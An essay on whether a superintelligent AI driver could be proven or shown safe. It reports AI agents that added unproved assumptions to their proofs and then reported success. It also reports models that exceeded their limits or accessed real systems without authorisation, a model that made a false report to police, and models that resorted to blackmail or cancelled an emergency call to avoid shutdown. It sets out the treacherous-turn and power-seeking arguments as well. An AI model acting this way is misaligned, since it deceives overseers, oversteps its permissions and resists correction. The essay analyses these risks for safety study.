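Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one that sorts small pictures into ten categories. It was right about 84% of the time, and for 66% of the pictures a verification tool could prove that its answer was correct and would stay the same if the picture changed slightly. A similar network, trained to resist changes four times as large, was right for 57% of the pictures, and the tool could prove this for 35%. Ordinary networks are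 right for more than 95% of the same pictures.

The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once, including the winner, which did so once. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

### The argument that it is impossible

Better tools may not be enough if the problem has no solution. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no program could reliably tell whether a superintelligent one will harm people. Their argument builds on Alan Turing's proof, from 1936, that no program can determine for every program and input whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. The argument has five steps:

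1. Suppose a perfect checker called Harm exists. Given any program and input, it always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone itself.
3. HaltHarm hurts people if T stops. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful instruction.
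4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. "Harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so the checker cannot exist.

For example, T might search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A car programmed to accelerate into a crowd after T finishes would be safe, because T would never finish. But knowing this requires a proof that no counterexample exists, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to find.

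Rice's theorem extends the result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no general method can always tell which programs have it. The theorem covers only what programs compute, so a program can still check how another is written, such as whether it is under a thousand lines long.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system could run any program, with the state of the world as input. Predicting whether the system will do harm would then be as hard as predicting this for all programs. They define containment as stopping the system whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise, and conclude that this is impossible.

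#### Why the result leaves room for proof

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular ones. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, for example, settles what that strange car would do. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) likewise notes that the halting problem doesn't exclude an algorithm that gives the right answer for some programs. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 very simple machines that, in 2016, nobody could prove would run forever. An online collaboration settled the last of them in 2024 with a machine-checked proof.

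A safety checker can also err on the side of caution, accepting only programs with a proof of safety and rejecting all others, including many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment rules this out because it requires letting every harmless program run. But a car company doesn't need to run every harmless program, because it can replace a rejected one with another that is easier to prove safe.

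The halting problem hardly arises in a driving program that must respond within a tenth of a second. A network of fixed size always finishes after the same number of steps, so a computer could in principle answer questions about a single response, though perhaps not within anyone's lifetime. The impossibility result is more relevant to a system that can write new programs and run them with no time limit.

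Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the programs and rejected the idea. They expect a superintelligent system to use a programming language that can express any program, and to need powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as input. Otherwise, they argue, it could not help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. The argument about language is weak, because seL4 was proved correct even though it is written in C, which is as general as any language. Their argument about usefulness is stronger, even though driving doesn't require solving problems of that scale. The best reason for using a superintelligent driver was that it could handle situations nobody had foreseen, and each restriction that makes a proof possible may remove some of that ability.

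### Plans for AI with guarantees

Several researchers want to build advanced AI around proofs from the start. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful systems should run only if they come with a proof that they meet requirements set by people. Neural networks are hard to verify because of their size, and in a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a way around this. His group trained a network to add numbers, automatically extracted the procedure it had learned as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. Nobody has extracted a readable procedure for recognising pedestrians, and there may not be a short one.

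*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a general scheme in which a system must have a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier is the program or method that establishes the guarantee, which can be a probability instead of a certainty. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every effect of the system that matters for the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

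The largest attempt to put this into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. It first aimed to have AI control physical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it cancelled a plan to train AI specially for this work because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

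ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, moving the programme away from problems that resemble driving. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the new focus on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that will use AI to help prove properties of widely used software and hardware. ARIA says the need is most urgent there, but Ammann still hopes to return to areas such as transport as the tools improve.

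One technique it supports would suit vehicles. A certificate is a function whose existence proves that a system stays safe, and checking one is much easier than finding it. For a car approaching a wall at speed *v*, with brakes that slow it at rate *a*, let

*B* = *v*²/2*a* − gap to the wall

The car can still stop in time as long as *B* is zero or less. Under full braking, the stopping distance and the gap shrink at the same rate, so *B* stays constant. A controller that always brakes fully before *B* rises above zero therefore never hits the wall. In harder cases, researchers train a neural network to act as the certificate and then verify the network. One set of examples in the 2026 competition covered nine control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the whole situation, but describing a busy junction takes far more.

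### The model of the road

Critics of these plans object that a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as the world model it uses. A kernel runs on a processor that people designed and documented, but there is no such documentation for roads, weather or pedestrians, and the available data about them are never complete.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that some proposals for formal verification would require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Driving is easier to verify because engineers understand tyres and brakes well, but they understand much less about what a cyclist will do next or how every possible scene will look to a camera.

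The input to a driving network is a grid of pixels, but the specification is about people and lanes, so a proof needs a model of which images each scene can produce, and that model may be questionable. For an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, one group used a second neural network that generates the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Ladner and colleagues report that verification tools can then handle both networks together, but any result covers only the images that the second network can produce, which may not include a wet taxiway at sunset.

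Supporters reply that a world model can be conservative instead of exact. Engineers don't have to predict a pedestrian's path if they can assume a maximum speed and allow for every possible movement. This works, but it can make the car too slow to be useful. Suppose pedestrians stand two metres from the lane and might run at 3 metres per second in any direction. One of them could be in front of the car in 0.67 seconds. A car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared can slow by only about 1.2 metres per second in that time. To guarantee that it stops in time, it would have to pass every pedestrian at no more than about 4 km/h.

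Engineers can let the car drive faster by assuming that people usually stay on the pavement. The guarantee then becomes a probability that depends on how often people run into the road, which can only be measured from road data. For the rarest dangers, that would again take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

Another possibility is to learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that software can analyse formally, and cites early work in which researchers could measure the error of the simplified model. But Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe to use. Small errors in what the system perceives or remembers can grow into dangerous decisions. A model that predicts traffic correctly 99.9% of the time could still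 be unsafe if most of its errors are about children.

### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the effort of producing proofs was enough on its own to keep formal verification rare. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes this mainly to people having to write the proofs by hand. AI can now write machine-checked proofs of very hard results, and the effort required has fallen sharply.

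In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe the most impressive software example. They used AI agents to write the proofs and verified xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long and covers several processors running at once and power cuts at any moment. It also shows that the kernel stays intact while running unverified programs.

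Nobody has to read those 1.6 million lines or trust the AI that wrote them, because a much smaller program checks every step. This is a major advantage when the author is superintelligent, because the proof is valid whatever the author's abilities or intentions, provided the checker is sound and the theorem states the right property.

AI is also improving the verification tools. The runner-up in the 2026 competition settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. Large projects can still be difficult. In *Vero* (2026), a test of building whole verified programs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the individual specifications, but that did not mean it could finish the programs.

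#### What is still expensive

Several of the problems Kaashoek and Zeldovich met had little to do with how hard the proofs were. The official model of the processor contained an error, which they found only because a property they needed could not be proved. One theorem, about recovering from crashes, was worthless because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long document that the researchers had not read in full. Another agent, unable to finish a proof, changed the kernel and added an unproved assumption that hid a bug. The researchers also had to supply most of the important abstractions, such as treating the disk as files and folders instead of individual bytes.

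Their main theorem limits which outputs the system may produce, but doesn't require it to produce any. A kernel that did nothing would satisfy the theorem, just as a car could meet a specification for safe driving by staying parked. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it does respond.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a similar experience with security software. AI agents wrote the software, and a verification tool confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. For one component, about six hours of supervision replaced roughly six weeks of a junior developer's work. But in a program for secure connections, an agent had swapped two items in the procedure for making encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified their order, and the error appeared only when the program tried to communicate with an independent program. Earlier, an agent had told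 the tool to assume the conditions it couldn't prove, and then reported success.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a formal specification helps Claude Opus 4.8 fix real software problems. A correct specification raised its success rate from 85% to 95%. When the model had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour. Better models may well close this gap for software, though people would still have to judge whether a specification matches what they meant.

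*Specula* (2026) found similar faults in AI-written models of existing systems, which often omit important behaviour and include situations that never occur. Engineers can compare a model of software with its code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model with an emulator, a simulated processor and a physical circuit board, and they could repeat each test as often as they liked. An AI system could propose a better model of a road as quickly as a model of software, but someone would still have to collect evidence from real roads, and evidence about rare events would take a long time to collect however well the system reasoned.

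As proofs become easier to produce, people's trust depends increasingly on the specification and the assumptions, which Ammann identifies as the parts that people most need to understand and audit. A superintelligent system would be very good at finding a design that satisfies a theorem, including one that exploits an omission in it. People could use the same ability in a separate system to search for such omissions before accepting the theorem.

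No current method comes close to proving that a superintelligent system is safe as a whole when it controls the car directly. The network would be far too large to verify, and nobody has a complete specification of safe driving or a reliable model of everything the car might meet. It is much more realistic to prove that a small program correctly checks each manoeuvre the system proposes.

Proof is also useful when the superintelligent system only develops the driving software. It could write a planning and braking program in ordinary code and a proof that the program always keeps the required distance. Engineers could check the proof in hours and spend most of their time examining its assumptions, such as the braking rate on wet roads. The component that detects pedestrians would probably still be a neural network, and the evidence that it works would come mainly from tests and real driving.

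## Do more capable systems fail less often?

Nobody can yet prove that a superintelligent driver would be safe, but people might accept one if it made far fewer mistakes than anything else on the road. Greater capability usually reduces the number of mistakes, but it doesn't always remove the worst ones, and a fleet of identical drivers can all make the same mistake at once.

### Average performance, consistency and worst cases

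Average performance is the share of attempts that succeed. Consistency is how often a system gets the same result when it repeats a task. Worst-case performance is how well it does in the situations it handles worst.

Suppose a car crosses 10,000 junctions, and at 10 of them a white lorry stands against a bright sky. Engineers replace the car's software with a much better version, but neither version can detect the lorry:

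| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at 9,990 ordinary junctions | 100 | 10 |
| Failures at 10 junctions with the lorry | 10 | 10 |
| Average success rate | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Success rate with the lorry | 0% | 0% |

The new software fails 82% less often, but its worst case is as bad as before. Its average failure rate also depends on how rare white lorries are. Anyone who knows about the weakness can park a white lorry at a junction and make the car fail there every time.

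Engineers can work around failures more easily when they are consistent. Two cars might each succeed at 90% of crossings over the same ten junctions. If one car always fails at the same junction and never at the others, engineers can remove that junction from its operating domain. If the other fails one time in ten at every junction, changing its route won't help.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

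The clearest evidence that a system with superhuman skill can still fail badly in some cases comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see the network's internal values. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

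The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo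 since 2019.

KataGo's developers then added ring positions to its training, and the original adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the improved program, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued for another year. For the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, in case the older type of network was to blame. They trained new adversaries against each:

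| Defence | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

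The defences did make attacks harder and more expensive. More computing during play helps too. *Beyond the Board*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that one adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions. Nobody seems to have published a stronger defence for Go since.

Go should be one of the easier domains in which to remove such weaknesses, because the rules are fixed, each player has few legal moves, and the program trains against an opponent that is trying to win. A car faces a much greater variety of situations. But other road users rarely search for ways to make it crash, so the Go results are better evidence about sabotage than about ordinary journeys. Protesters in San Francisco did sabotage driverless cars in 2023, immobilising them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

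KataGo is also superhuman only at Go. A human beginner can learn to avoid the ring trick from a short explanation, and a superintelligent system might work out that an opponent was setting a trap. Such a system could also help find weaknesses in other systems. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. If a superintelligent system could find attacks with less computing, engineers could use it to search a smaller driving program for weaknesses before release.

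### Does reliability keep pace with capability?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general-purpose models as agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the tests comprised 165 general office tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made some of the tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

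They scored the consistency of outcomes with a simple formula. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

This measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranged from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability score combines consistency, tolerance of changed conditions, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to do the same task.

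The four most accurate agents, however, also had the four highest scores for consistent outcomes, between 0.81 and 0.87. More capable agents also broke fewer rules. Another language model judged that the weakest agent followed all the rules in 67% of cases and the strongest in 99%.

Even so, the strongest agent's score of 0.85 for consistent outcomes implies mixed results on roughly a fifth of the tasks. Its stated confidence also barely distinguished its successes from its failures. It had a 0.54 probability of rating a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This would be a serious weakness in a driverless car, which has to recognise when to stop or ask for help.

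In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept in principle that enough capability would eventually solve the problem of reliability. They think that agents working alone in high-stakes jobs would need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They calculate that agents would become perfectly reliable in about three years if the recent trend continued in a straight line, but they doubt that it will, because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before.

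Driving may require a success rate even higher than 99.999%. If a car faced one situation per mile in which a mistake would cause a crash, that rate would mean 10 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities had about four police-reported crashes per million miles.

The study shows that a company can't infer consistency from a high average and has to measure it separately. It doesn't show that cars would have the same problem, because it covers office work and its newest models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

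### Random errors and systematic ones

Suppose ten cars should all be in the centre of their lanes, but each is 30 centimetres too far to the left. This error is systematic. If five are 30 centimetres to the left and five are 30 centimetres to the right, the errors are random, and the cars are in the right place on average. Statisticians separate the two with the formula

error = bias² + variance

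where bias is the average deviation from the target and variance is the spread around that average. Both groups of cars have an average squared error of 900 square centimetres. It consists entirely of bias in the first group and entirely of variance in the second.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this method to study how language models fail. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from three leading models of 2025 and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge and programming. For each set of questions, they calculated the share of error that came from variance.

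Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and improved fastest on the hardest questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Errors also became more random the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This was true even among answers to the same question, where longer and shorter answers were about equally accurate.

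The share of a model's errors that are random can rise even when the number of random errors stays the same. If a model goes from eight systematic errors and two random ones to two of each, the random share rises from 20% to 50%.

If these results apply to driving, a more capable driver would make fewer mistakes on routine journeys and would tend to repeat the ones it still made. In unusual situations, where a superintelligent driver is supposed to help most, its mistakes would be harder to predict, particularly if it had to reason for a long time.

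Random errors are easier to reduce while the system is running. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the same model and found that the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A car could similarly generate several plans and compare them before it acts, if it has time, but it can't repeat a turn that has already gone wrong. Systematic errors are easier for engineers to reproduce and correct, but every car with the same software will make them until they are fixed.

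### Is reliability the right goal?

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that people who try to make models more reliable often confuse reliability with safety. Dobbe draws on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how people, machines and organisations together cause accidents. On this view, a single component can be reliable, but safety is a property only of the whole system and how it is used.

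High reliability is not sufficient for safety, because a system can cause harm even when every component works as intended. In a mild example, during the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars and remote workers all worked as intended, but too many cars requested help at once.

High reliability is not necessary for safety either. Dobbe gives the example of aviation weather forecasts, which are sometimes wrong. Flying is still safe because pilots receive new measurements during the flight and train for sudden weather changes. A superintelligent driver could similarly make some mistakes without hurting anyone, as long as something else caught them in time.

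Dobbe also uses Leveson's idea of the "curse of flexibility". The strength of materials limits how complicated a physical machine can become. Software has no such limit, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should do, or even what it shouldn't do. Dobbe considers general-purpose AI the extreme case, because people can use it for almost anything and can't follow its internal workings. Dobbe concludes that a simpler system that engineers can analyse may be the more logical choice for many safety-critical uses.

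Waymo's robotaxis rely heavily on large neural networks that nobody fully understands, yet they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. No one has written a pedestrian detector in simple, readable code that works nearly as well as a neural network. Replacing the networks with something easier to understand would probably cause more crashes, so simplicity can't be a requirement for every part of a safety-critical system.

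Dobbe's broader argument fits the robotaxis better. Waymo restricts where its cars drive, provides remote assistance and monitors the cars after release, so its safety record measures the whole service. Its software also has only one job, so people can count its mistakes even when nobody can explain them. Robotaxis are therefore evidence that an opaque system can be safe enough when people design the service around it and measure the results, but they are much weaker evidence about a general-purpose opaque system.

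### The questions a buyer can skip

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) uses policing to illustrate another advantage of specialised systems. To build a narrow tool, developers have to define the task, collect examples of correct answers, inspect the data and measure the errors. They do this to make the tool work, but in the process they also answer many of the questions on which safety depends.

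A buyer can use a general-purpose model without first defining acceptable performance. A police force, for example, can have one summarise witness statements by writing a short instruction, without deciding what counts as a good summary or how often a bad one would be acceptable. Relins and Birks say that safety work then becomes optional. They recommend using a narrow tool wherever practical and giving a written explanation for any exception. They would also treat a system as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs any step in it, however specialised the product looks.

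GPT-6 Astra drove in DrivingBench without anyone first collecting examples of good driving. A company that started this way would have none of the evidence that developers of specialised cars gather as they work.

The argument is weaker for driving than for policing, because crashes are much easier to count than misleading summaries and the new UN rules require a safety case whichever kind of model a manufacturer uses. The argument applies more strongly to vehicles that don't need such approval, such as those in a private warehouse or mine, where a manager might connect a general-purpose model to a forklift because it seems to work. Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow tools have a record of failures in criminal justice, so these steps don't guarantee a safe result.

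### When a whole fleet fails at once

Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately. One may be drunk and another looking at a phone, but neither affects a driver in another city. If every car in a fleet runs the same model, a single fault can make many of them fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Suppose a million human drivers each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of an injury crash on any given day. They will average 50 crashes a day. A million automated cars average only 5 unrelated crashes a day, but they share a hidden fault. On any given day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something triggers the fault and 45,000 cars crash. The automated fleet therefore also averages 50 crashes a day (5 + 45,000/1,000).

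| | Human drivers | Fleet with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average crashes per day | 50 | 50 |
| Crashes on a typical day | About 50 | About 5 |
| A very bad day | 80 or more, about once in 50 years | About 45,000, about once in three years |

Hospitals that can treat the victims of 50 crashes a day could not cope with 45,000 crashes in one day, so more of the injured would die even though the average number of crashes is the same.

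The fleet's record would also be misleading. The chance of a full year without the fault is about 69% (0.999³⁶⁵), and after such a year the company would truthfully report that its cars had crashed a tenth as often as human drivers. The test-mile calculations assume that failures are independent, which isn't true when the cars share a fault.

Even a weak connection between cars matters in a large fleet. If *N* cars each have a probability *p* of crashing on a given day, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the daily total is

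√(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*))

If a fleet of a million cars averages 50 crashes, the standard deviation of the number of crashes is about 7 when the cars crash independently. A correlation of only 0.01 between any two cars raises it to about 707.

The numbers in the example are invented, and nothing close to it has happened. The best-known shared failures of robotaxis, at dark traffic lights and stopped school buses, did little physical harm. Human drivers don't fail entirely independently either, since fog or ice can cause many crashes on the same morning. An important advantage of a shared model is that engineers can correct a mistake in every car after a single crash, which they can't do with human drivers.

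Companies can reduce the danger by releasing each update to a small share of their cars first. If 1% of the fleet in the example had the fault when something triggered it, about 450 cars would crash instead of 45,000. This works only if the trigger occurs during the trial, so a fault that appears only in a rare kind of storm could easily reach the whole fleet before anyone noticed it.

Using several different models might help, but they may share faults, as several versions of a program can. Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two separately built programs, without training against either. Those rates are low, but people who understood the ring trick have used it to beat both programs and several others. Hägele and colleagues cite research which found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Having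 two brands of superintelligent driver might therefore protect a city less than it appears to.

A fault in a general-purpose system could also affect more than cars. If the same model drove taxis, managed traffic lights and dispatched ambulances, one error could cause crashes and delay the emergency response.

Using a superintelligent system only for development doesn't remove the problem. If several manufacturers used it to write their driving software, each brand would run a different program, but all the programs could contain the same mistake.

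## What if the system's aims differ from ours?

A superintelligent driver whose aims conflicted with people's could be dangerous even if it drove superbly. It could behave well until it chose a time and place to cause harm, whereas a fault shared by many cars, such as a blind spot for white lorries, causes crashes when cars happen to meet the conditions that trigger it. Engineers who find a blind spot can retrain the cars, but a system with conflicting aims might have a reason to stop them.

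An "aim" here is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards, as Stockfish steers towards checkmate. A system can have an aim in this sense without being conscious or feeling anything.

### Why many goals lead to the same behaviour

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems with very different goals would all tend to try to keep running, gain resources and stop people from changing those goals, because each of these helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls these instrumental goals.

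Suppose a city puts one system in charge of all its driverless cars and tells it to minimise travel time over the next ten years. Even without malice, the system would have reason to do things the city never asked for. Staying switched on would serve the goal, because journeys would be slower without the system, and so would taking control of the traffic lights. If residents later decide that they want quiet streets more than fast journeys, engineers will try to change the goal, but preventing that change would serve the system's current goal.

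Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), argues against the common reply that people could always switch a dangerous system off. He says a superintelligent system would already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. It wouldn't need to fear death, only to recognise that it can't achieve its objective once it is off.

A simple count shows why so many goals have this effect. Suppose a system could bring about 100 different outcomes, 99 of which require it to keep running and one of which is shutting down. If its goal ranked the outcomes at random, shutting down would come first only 1% of the time. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved more general results of this kind for idealised decision problems. The count shows how easily the problem could arise, but we can infer little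 from it about how often the problem will arise, because developers don't choose goals at random and they try hard to produce systems that accept correction.

The time a goal covers also matters. Preventing a shutdown next week doesn't help software that only chooses the best path for the next ten seconds, but it might greatly help a system that plans for a whole city over ten years. Specialised driving software is much closer to the first case, while a superintelligent system would at least be able to plan over years.

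### Why it might behave well at first

Bostrom also describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough to succeed. A small calculation shows the logic. Let *U* be how much a system achieves, by its own standard, if it goes on obeying people, and *V* how much it achieves if it successfully escapes their control. If it tries and fails, people retrain it and it achieves nothing. With a probability *p* of success, trying is worthwhile only if

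*pV* > *U*

If *U* is 10 and *V* is 100, the system obeys as long as its chance of success is below 10%. During a trial with 50 closely watched cars, the chance might be 0.1%, and the system would drive exactly as a well-meaning one would. With 50 million cars on the road, the chance might be 15%, and the same software would stop obeying.

Good behaviour during the trial would then be no evidence of the system's aims. An assessor who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the system was hostile should still think so after a billion perfect miles, because a hostile system would have driven them just as well. This is worse than a model recognising tests, because the system could behave well on ordinary journeys too.

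However, this strategy is hard to carry out, because the system would have to judge its chances accurately and every copy would have to avoid revealing anything for years. Less capable systems would probably make clumsy attempts first, which would give people some warning.

### What control of a fleet would add

A hostile system that drives a car could hurt people directly, because it already controls two tonnes of moving metal. A hostile chatbot would first have to persuade someone or break into something. One car can kill several people, and a coordinated fleet can do far more harm. Waymo's cars blocked traffic unintentionally during the San Francisco power cut. A hostile system could deliberately block key bridges, tunnels and hospital entrances at the same time.

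Cars alone could not kill everyone, because people could go indoors and the cars would soon run out of fuel or charge. That would take other means, such as an engineered disease. The cars might help by keeping police, engineers and medical staff from responding, and their cameras would show the system what people were doing.

Dependence on the cars would make the system harder to stop. Cruise could suspend its driverless service in 2023 because hardly anyone relied on it. Thirty years after a superintelligent system took over driving, many people might have no car or licence, and hospitals and supermarkets might rely on the fleet for staff and deliveries. The first evidence of hostile aims would probably be ambiguous, perhaps a few hundred cars taking odd routes one night. Officials would have to weigh the certain disruption of a shutdown against a danger that might not exist. The better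 the system had driven until then, the more people would depend on it and the more pressure officials would face to leave it on.

A superintelligent system that only gave advice would have fewer opportunities to cause harm than one that drove cars, though it could propose a plan whose harmful purpose the people checking it missed. One that only wrote the driving software could hide a flaw that would take effect years later, but engineers could turn off the superintelligent system without stopping the cars.

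### What current systems do

No existing system is known to have a hostile long-term plan, but several have worked around limits that people set. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case in which its Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get round limits on their tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and falsely claimed to have seen someone matching the description.

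*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes unintended behavior during evaluations of Claude. Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The detailed examples come from ordinary work such as searching the web and collecting data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could check its safeguards. It thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cases.

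These cases are directly relevant to driving. A car that can't reach its destination within its operating domain should stop or turn back. One that treated a road closure as something to work around could kill people, whatever its deeper aims. But Claude was still trying to finish tasks people had given it, so the cases are much weaker evidence that a system would pursue secret aims of its own.

More serious incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as severe, although in most of them the model probably had no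 chance to do anything similar. When researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. However, Anthropic reports that the models never departed from the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a much higher rate in its tests of Claude Mythos 5, which asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. The task itself called for breaking into computers, so the result is more relevant to whether such a system could reach cars from outside than to how it would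 drive.

#### Experiments on harmful aims

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put AI models in charge of a fictional company's email. The messages suggested that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 turned to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The Decoder reports that the models were mostly safe only when the scenario contained no threat to the model and no conflict between goals, and that instructions not to cause harm reduced the misconduct but did not eliminate it.

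In a variation closer to a safety-critical task, an executive was trapped in a server room, and the model could cancel the emergency call that would save him. Many models cancelled the call in at least some runs. The researchers had designed these situations to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, so the rates don't predict how often a system driving a taxi would do anything comparable. The experiments do show what a model may do when threatened with replacement, and a driving system could face that threat too.

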